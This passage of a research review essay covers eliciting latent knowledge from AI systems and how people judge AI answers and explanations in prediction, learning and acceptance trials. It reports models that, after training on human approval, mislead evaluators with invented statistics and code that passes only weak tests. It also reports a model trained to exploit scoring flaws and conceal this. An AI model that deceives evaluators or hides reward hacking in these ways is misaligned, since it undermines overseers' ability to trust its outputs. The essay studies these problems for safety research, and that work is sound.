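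Developers could also penalise the reporter for using more computation. This should favour the translator, which can reuse what the system has already worked out, over the human simulator, which has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation to answer a single question. But the system's picture may be enormous. If it has ten trillion variables, finding the diamond among them could take more work than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought this remedy more promising than the others, especially when combined with a check for consistency across cases. For example, it would be suspicious if a reporter mentioned tampering when the camera showed it but not in a nearly identical case when the camera didn't. A bad reporter might learn to look consistent too, but they called that objection "very far from watertight".

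### Progress since 2021

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. When ARC invited outside proposals, it said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could still describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines ARC's later approach, which is to look inside the predictor for differences between cases where a diamond stays and cases where it only appears to stay.

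Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of the original argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor one system over another when both behave optimally in training. The method may produce a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, even though all its feedback was correct. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a system can learn to predict them, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest.

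The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that training will usually fail. It may not apply to a method that also favours some internal workings over others, for example by penalising computation. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers reason using the same variables, so they leave out the difficulty of translating concepts that people lack.

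Experiments have been more encouraging, but the researchers running them already know the truth. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a paper on video models, summarises two of them. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues created test cases for methods of drawing out secrets by training models to use a secret, such as a hidden word, while denying that they knew it.

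### What training on approval did to human judgement

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

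The researchers trained the models using automated substitutes for human approval. The reading task had two versions, one with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with one trained on general chatbot ratings. In a pilot study for the programming task, people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

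Then 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The models' real accuracy barely changed, but people's judgements did:

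| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows how often a person approves a wrong output, which is the false-trust problem from the model's side. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they had not become careless.

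Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot, for example because it started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Training also made the programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

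Wen and colleagues also tried a classifier that reads activations. It had recognised bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Success on planted deception is therefore not enough reason to rely on a detector. The classifier may also have failed because the RLHF model's activations did not represent its programs as wrong.

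### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, too little to work out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could improve only its arguments. When the three researchers ran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

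Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but again did not fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or the smaller changes must therefore explain part of the original result.

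They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not run the human study again. Their criticism does not undo the finding that people who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after the training. But it does mean that we can learn little from the size of the effect about normal training, in which developers would try to give both models enough information. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

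Neither team tested the case most relevant to machine findings, in which the model has the whole passage and the reward model doesn't. This case is the most relevant because a system with a finding knows more than its evaluators do. Such a model could earn its reward by being right only if right answers also happened to sound better.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and later work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measures: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions the increases were smaller, ranging from 4.1% for paltering to 9.8% for weasel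 words.

### Explanations written to protect wrong answers

Wen and colleagues' models became misleading without anyone intending it. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) measured how readers respond when someone misleads them on purpose. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations in a range of styles, and the researchers discarded those that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

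| Ratings | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the reader's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

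Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of ratings, and in these they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. That comparison probably understates how well they could spot errors, because people who recognised an error from their own knowledge would often have given that as their reason, which leaves their ratings out of the 65%. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

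The results are more worrying when broken down by subject and difficulty. Participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business, where people most need explanations.

The explanations that best preserved trust resembled expert communication, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally preserved less trust. Readers with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust by nearly 0.6 points when the answer was wrong, compared with 0.19 for those with less formal education. People aged 18 to 24 lowered theirs by only 0.14 and those over 65 by 1.07, though few participants were over 65.

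Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. This group had the highest trust in wrong answers, at 4.61. But it rated all answers highly, and still distinguished right from wrong better than most, rating right answers at 5.78. That gap of 1.17 points was the largest of any group.

The study measured stated trust, and participants did not have to act on any answer. Three in four answers were wrong, which is an unusually bad record for an adviser, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. A system that was usually right might keep its readers' trust for longer.

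### Defences and their costs

**Rewarding tested performance.** In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on approval. On programming, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, however, the arguments were generally unconvincing, because the reward did not depend on them, and many evaluators chose "unsure". A reward based on readers' results on a later test would depend on the explanation too, but developers would need readers, new cases, time for teaching and an answer key. An engine can supply the key for chess and a proof checker can for mathematics, but nothing can when only the vault's system has detected that the diamond is missing.

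**One option is to separate the explainer's reward from the answer's.** If approval of the explanation doesn't affect the model that finds the answer, training doesn't push that model towards answers that are easy to defend. Kim and Lee's translator works this way. The approach requires a second round of training, and the explanation may have little to do with how the first model reached its answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the roles within one model by training an "honest persona" to report on the model's behaviour. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its scoring and to conceal this, the persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that some of this success may come from shortcuts, because an outside model wrote the training data. Separation protects the answer but doesn't settle how to score the explainer.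 If nobody can check its explanations, they can only be scored by approval, and the explainer can still learn to persuade.

**Developers can train against a deliberately misleading explainer.** The sneaky prover in prover-verifier games plays this role, and the operator who tries to fool observers of the vault is a human version of it. This method directly targets the errors that people are likely to miss, but developers lose some accuracy and build a model that is good at deceiving. They also have to know which explanations are misleading, so the training leaves out honest-looking errors that nobody knows enough to label.

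A reader who sees the best argument for each answer is less dependent on one persuasive text, and researchers have begun to try this with people. Two arguments take longer to read than one, and a strong case for a wrong answer may talk some readers out of the right one. The method's usefulness depends on the truth being easier to defend to that reader than a falsehood. When the reader can't follow the deciding fact, two fluent arguments may leave them no better off than one. Christiano and colleagues' objection to AI assistants also applies here, since it holds even if every debate goes well.

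Fan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a less demanding measure: automatically checking every number and citation and marking any that lack support. This would have exposed the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' example, but not a misleading selection of real quotations.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training with unreliable feedback. During training, a label tells the model how gullible its evaluator is, and afterwards the label says that the evaluator is strict. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correcting a wrong sum always scored 1 point, while agreeing with it scored between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the stated gullibility, so agreeing sometimes scored higher. With a label for a stricter evaluator than any in training, the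 model agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. Shuffling the labels during training removed the benefit, so the model was using their meaning.

The average combines different results from nine training runs. Six learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three went on agreeing with users. Harris and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew the sums. A developer whose model explained a finding that nobody could check would not know which kind of run had produced the model.

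## Testing with people: can they predict and learn?

Most of the experiments so far used language models as readers. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to give people a task and score the results. Explanations of how a system behaves suit a *prediction trial*, in which people forecast the system's answers with and without the explanation. Explanations of a finding suit a *learning trial*, in which people study the explanation and then solve new problems alone.

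### A prediction trial

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Hong and Roth chose 50 questions that GPT-4 had already answered and explained, and prepared seven changed versions of each. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four came from fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some".

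The trial worked as follows:

1. A participant read the original question, GPT-4's answer and one of the changed questions.
2. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the changed question.
3. They predicted yes or no and wrote a short reason. The instructions told them to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.
4. In a second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

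People's average confidence in their predictions of GPT-4 rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Even if each phase contained 700 independent predictions (100 for each kind of question), the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the trial doesn't show that the explanations improved accuracy.

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
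|---|---|---|
| Added a supporting fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" or "always" | 82% | 84% |
| Imagined a different condition | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

People did worse than a coin toss when the new question imagined a different condition. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, that the game would damage them, and that they are awards for acting. In the new question, the Oscars had been modified to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. That removes only some of GPT-4's objections, and people can't tell from the explanation which of them decided the answer.

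The participants' written reasons show that they did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. When the explanation did not cover the condition that had changed, they often had to guess. Convincing but irrelevant details in some explanations also led people to abandon correct predictions. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

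In the two-phase design, everyone saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so some of the extra confidence may come from having already thought about it. Researchers could avoid this by showing each question only once and randomly choosing, for each participant, which questions come with an explanation.

### The same trial with model judges

Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions on a larger set of questions. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern.

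These gains are far larger than the 2 points for people, partly because the scoring was different. A judge could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. For GPT-4's chains of thought, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by an average of 16 points across the seven kinds of question, but by only about 2 points on the questions it chose to answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more often. Counting only answered questions removes most of the apparent difference between people and the model, though the comparison is rough because the judge answered different questions in the two phases.

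Predictors may also assume that a model will repeat its first answer. Hong and Roth measured this only in the model judges. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model had written the changed question, the judges predicted a repeat of that answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often with an explanation than without one. For the other four kinds of question, the change ranged from a 15-point fall to a 1-point rise. A fall is not always an improvement, because the judge has to predict GPT-4's answer, and GPT-4 may repeat its mistake.

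### Michie's three levels

A person can learn to predict a system without learning anything about its subject. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that concerns the subject itself. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe Michie's three levels:

- **Weak** machine learning makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- **Strong** machine learning also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a set of rules.
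- **Ultra-strong** machine learning also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

Muggleton and colleagues consider most modern machine learning weak in this sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do research.

To test for it, researchers divide people at random into two groups. Both study the same examples, but only one also receives the machine's explanation. Everyone then solves new problems without help:

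learning gain = mean score of the explained group − mean score of the self-taught group

The explanation helps if the gain is positive and harms if it is negative. Subtracting the self-taught group's score accounts for what people learn from the examples alone. If the explained group scores 70% and the self-taught group 65%, the explanation has added only 5 points, however poorly both groups would have done at the start.

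### Early successes and a harmful explanation

Muggleton and colleagues reported the first success. They invented a chemistry in which substances are linked like members of a family tree, and two substances react if one is the other's grandparent. The rules came from Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, a method called *inductive logic programming*. The participants were 43 students who already knew a logic programming language.

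One group of 22 people tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on a test, then 5.24 on a similar test after reading Metagol's rules. A second group, which received the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. The learning gain between the groups is therefore 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points. Including the successful student, who scored 7, would raise the first group's initial average to 2.00 and reduce the gain to 2.33. The effect is large either way, but the task was chosen to be hard to work out and easy to follow once the rule is stated.

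*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) later examined whether the order of lessons matters, using merge sort, a method that sorts a list by repeatedly combining shorter sorted lists. It defines the effect of a curriculum as the difference in scores between people who learn merging first and people who learn sorting first. The score is the rank correlation between a participant's arrangement and the correct one, so an almost correct order earns most of the credit. Explanations written from templates helped people rediscover merge sort, according to a later summary by the same research group.

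*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that an explanation can also make people perform worse. The study used the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then practised on nine more, with or without explanations, and took another test of 15 positions.

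The main comparison had 29 people in each group, all with middling scores on the first test. The explanations had different effects depending on how far away the win was:

| Task | Gist of the machine's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | None found |
| Win in two moves | Create two threats while the opponent has none | Better than self-study (*p* = 0.028) |
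| Win in three moves | Create one threat now and prepare two for the next turn | Performance fell (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a *cognitive window*. An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to use than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saved no effort, because anyone can look for a line to complete. The three-move rule, with seven clauses, was too long. When participants described their strategies, those recruited online rarely covered more than two clauses, and students rarely more than four. People who remember only part of a strategy may do worse than people who rely on their own judgement.

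This account is plausible, but the trial doesn't test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same participants. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effects. Many adults already played well and had little to learn, and the information overwhelmed the middle-school pupils.

The possibility of harm also affects how much to tell a reader. In the invented chess example, the full explanation raised both readers' test scores, and its only drawback was the time it took. A full explanation of the three-move strategy lowered the score, so an explainer would do better to teach part of it or nothing.

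### Can a language model write the lesson?

In the Island Game and merge sort trials, people wrote the templates that turned the machine's rules into ordinary language. Writing them takes expert effort for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could translate the rules instead.

They chose a problem about finding faults. An electrical circuit contains exactly one broken gate, so its lightbulb is off. A person can supply power at one of several points and see whether the bulb comes on. If it does, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the information that a test gives is

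*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four scores 1. A split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. Some circuits have no even split, so Ai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best available test scored 1. A participant who chose a fairly good test received partial credit.

A pipeline produced the explanations. An inductive logic program learned the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. Two models trained on computer code put the resulting programs into plain English, and a reasoning model combined their accounts into one explanation. Three model judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored it for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth. They rated the pipeline's explanations above those from a reasoning model working alone and above the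 templates from the Island Game and merge sort trials. Experts read the top quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

Of 150 people recruited online, 144 remained after Ai and colleagues excluded six who took unusually long. Everyone went through the three lessons on circuits with feedback on their answers, under one of three conditions:

- **Self-study** (40 people) had no explanations.
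- **Model-written explanations** (62 people) came from the pipeline.
- **Expert-written explanations** (42 people) were short texts by people who knew the strategy.

Participants then worked on 15 new problems: five about circuits, five about water pipes with one blockage, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy is the same in all three settings, so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

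The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the three conditions on circuits (*p* = 0.32), water flow (*p* = 0.85) or list search (*p* = 0.41), so the pipeline failed Michie's standard.

Ai and colleagues then looked for effects in smaller groups. They split participants by their performance on the first problem, which left 56 stronger learners and 88 weaker ones. The table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, for the stronger learners:

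| Problems | Stronger learners included | Expert-written against self-study | Expert-written against model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | All | 1.08 (*p* = 0.046) | 0.97 (*p* = 0.038) |
| List search | Those who read for longer | 1.35 (*p* = 0.046) | 1.31 (*p* = 0.046) |
| Water flow, difficult problems only | Those who read quickly | 1.26 (*p* = 0.052) | 0.93 (*p* = 0.046) |

A difference of one standard deviation is very large for a few short lessons. But these groups were small, and the benefit appeared among slow readers for one kind of problem and quick readers for another. Researchers who test many subgroups tend to find some large differences by chance. The results justify a new trial with stronger learners, but they don't establish that expert explanations help them. Even among the stronger learners, model-written explanations did no better than self-study on circuits (*p*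 = 0.75).

### Why the model-written lessons may have failed

Ai and colleagues attribute the failure to complexity. For the third lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell people to compare the sizes of the two groups for every test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model-written text contains the same advice but is more than 300 words long. It also introduces four tools, such as a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", whose names readers have to learn before they can follow the steps. The judges had not penalised the text for its length or its named tools.

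The second lesson may have had a more basic problem. Suppose a gate receives power both from the test point and through a cable that bypasses that point. If the bulb comes on, the gate must be working, because the bulb needs its output. The model-written explanation nevertheless lists such a gate as possibly faulty. Ai and colleagues chose this text because they believed it described the strategy correctly, but the lesson used a circuit with a bypass. Some participants may have learned little because the explanation contradicted the feedback they received. If so, shortening the text wouldn't have solved the problem.

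The trial also can't rule out a modest benefit. With groups of 40 and 62, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.57 standard deviations and often misses smaller ones. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones might write better lessons. A new trial could separate the possible causes by comparing a long correct text, a short correct text and self-study.

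### Designing a trial that can give an answer

**The self-taught group needs the same examples, time and feedback as the explained group.** The grandmaster study had no such group. In the circuits trial, people with explanations also saw parts of the diagrams highlighted, so if they had done better, it would have been unclear whether the words or the highlights had helped.

The test cases also have to be new. The final test in the Island Game reused positions from the first test after rotating or flipping them, so a good memory could have helped people in either group. Problems that look different are a stricter test. For example, asking people who have learned to test a circuit to search an ordered list should show whether they understood the principle of halving the possibilities or only memorised where to test.

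The result may also depend on when people are tested. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people to predict the routes of two simulated robots. One group only made predictions, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected wrong routes. Narayan tested everyone immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later, because studies in schools had found that the benefits of correcting errors often appear only after a delay. Between the tests, the prediction-only group got slightly worse and the other two improved, but the differences were not significant.

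People also drop out before a delayed test. Narayan started with 39 participants, and 30 returned. The group that explained its reasoning shrank from 13 to 8, while the group that only made predictions shrank from 14 to 12. If the people who struggle most are the least likely to return, a group's average can rise even though nobody has improved. Researchers should compare each person's second score with their own first score, and report the first scores of those who dropped out.

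Small trials are the most common problem. A standard rule of thumb for two equal groups is

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a true effect of that size. An effect of half a standard deviation needs 64 people per group, and an effect of 0.3 needs about 178. The Island Game had 29 in each group and Narayan had at most 14, so they could reliably detect only large effects. Studying subgroups takes more people again, because each subgroup has to be large enough.

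Above all, researchers have to measure performance instead of asking people whether they understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how a device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

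A machine's explanation can give people a similar feeling without improving their ability. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A developer who relied on such ratings would favour explanations that don't correct people's mistakes.

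Asking participants to state the rule in their own words is more informative than asking for a rating. In an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, students read logical rules with meaningless labels and tried to name the relationship each rule described. Those who correctly named the "ancestor" rule averaged 5.75 right answers on 7 questions about it, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. But asking people to state the rule can't replace a test on new problems, because some people can use a rule they can't put into words. In the Island Game, nobody gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy.

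### When a model judge can stand in for people

Trials with people are slow, so developers will want to use model judges for at least part of the work. Prediction trials give limited support for this. Explanations raised average accuracy for both people and models, but their individual predictions often differed. Hong and Roth report that the weaker of their two model judges gave the same yes-or-no answer as people in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. The stronger judge agreed with people in about 57% of cases, so the more capable model was not a better substitute.

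The judges would also have been misleading about where explanations help. When a changed question added a supporting fact, people improved by 6 points, their largest gain, while GPT-4.1 improved by 1 point with GPT-4's chains of thought, its smallest gain. When the question changed a word such as "all", people improved by 2 points and GPT-4.1 by 23. The human differences are too small to rank the kinds of question with confidence, but they don't support the judge's ranking.

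The judges in the circuits trial only had to rate the explanations, not use them. The three judges gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that told readers to count the gates on either side of a test point, a method that gives the wrong answer in many circuits. Their high ratings for the pipeline also did not predict any benefit to learners, so a high rating does not guarantee learning. However, we cannot tell from the trial whether the judges would have ranked the pipeline's texts and the expert-written texts in the wrong order, because Ai and colleagues report no ratings for the expert-written texts, which the judges could use as reference answers.

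A model that performs the task, as Cetin and colleagues' students did, is a better substitute for a person than one that gives an opinion, because researchers can check its answers. But the model may already know how to search by halving, in which case it learns nothing from the explanation. It can also easily keep track of a seven-clause strategy, so testing it would not reveal the overload that harmed the Island Game's players.

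Developers can test whether a particular judge is good enough by comparing its scores with the results of a learning trial with people. The trial should use a range of explanations, including some that are short, long or subtly wrong. If the judge's scores rank the explanations in the same order as the learning gains, the judge can screen new explanations of the same kind for similar readers. Developers should repeat the comparison with people after training an explainer against that judge, in case the explainer has learned to exploit it.

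## Testing with people: do they accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

Someone who gets an answer and an explanation from a model often only needs to decide whether to accept that answer. They may have no time to learn the subject and no need to predict the model's other answers, so prediction and learning trials don't measure how well the explanation helps them. Researchers can measure this with an *acceptance trial*, in which people judge a mixture of right and wrong answers. The trial must include wrong answers because otherwise an explanation that made people accept everything would score very well.

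Four percentages describe the result:

- *Recall* is the share of right answers that people accept.
- The *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that people accept.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all judgements that are correct, whether people accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.
- *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong.

Suppose a reader sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers and accepts 80 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Recall is 80%, the wrong-acceptance rate is 60%, and accuracy is (80 + 40) / 200 = 60%. False trust is 60 / 140 = 43%.

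Ratings of trust or helpfulness can't replace these measures. Readers should trust only right answers, so a high average trust rating may be good or bad. People may also rate an explanation as helpful because it removed their doubts, even doubts they should have kept, and training on human approval encourages such explanations.

### Five ways of presenting the same answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an acceptance trial with 125 people in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problems. They received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct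 judgement.

One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation from a different model, DeepSeek V3, with reasons to believe the answer was correct. A third group saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a fourth saw a short summary of it. The last group saw a two-sided explanation from V3, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
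|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The accuracy figures are from the paper's appendix. Some of those in its main text differ slightly and don't match the acceptance rates.)

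Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In their results, however, the answer-only group had the highest false trust. The one-sided group accepted more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did (58.0% compared with 54.2%), but it also accepted many more of the right ones (74.0% compared with 60.4%), so wrong answers made up a smaller share of everything it accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more harm is done by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one.

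The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. In the table, the summary also had both effects, though smaller ones. With the trace, people accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers and about as many wrong ones as before, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of traces as persuasive but uninformative.

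One problem suggests how arguments on both sides might help. R1 had correctly worked out an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer was that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule or got −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation, but it didn't identify any mistake R1 had actually made. A reader who noticed that all the objections were hypothetical would have had some reason to accept the answer, but the trial didn't test whether readers noticed.

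### How much could be chance

The paper's significance tests compare each of the other groups only with the two-sided group. Of the twelve comparisons of recall, wrong acceptances and accuracy, two were significant. People who saw only the answer were less accurate (*p* = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers (*p* = 0.017). A strict correction for twelve comparisons would require *p* below about 0.004, which neither result meets. The confidence intervals for the simple differences in percentages also include zero. For example, the two-sided group's accuracy was 7.3 points higher than the answer-only group's, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

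No test compares one-sided explanations or traces with the answer alone. The 3.8-point difference in wrong acceptances between the one-sided and answer-only groups has a standard error of about 7 points, because each figure comes from only about 100 judgements. The trial therefore gives some support to two-sided explanations, but almost none to the claim that other explanations make people accept more wrong answers than they would with no explanation.

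The helpfulness ratings are more clear-cut. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations were written by a model that had not seen R1's reasoning, and their readers accepted the most wrong answers. Participants judged the answer correctly 55.8% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they called it unhelpful.

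Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. Two-sided explanations did best on problems people thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 64.0%. On problems people said they could not solve, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but people reading about a machine's finding usually can't solve the problem themselves.

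### Larger trials

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that explanations can make people less likely to reject wrong answers. The study tested 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer.

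That average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they doubted answers without being able to find better ones.

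Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the model's accuracy. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

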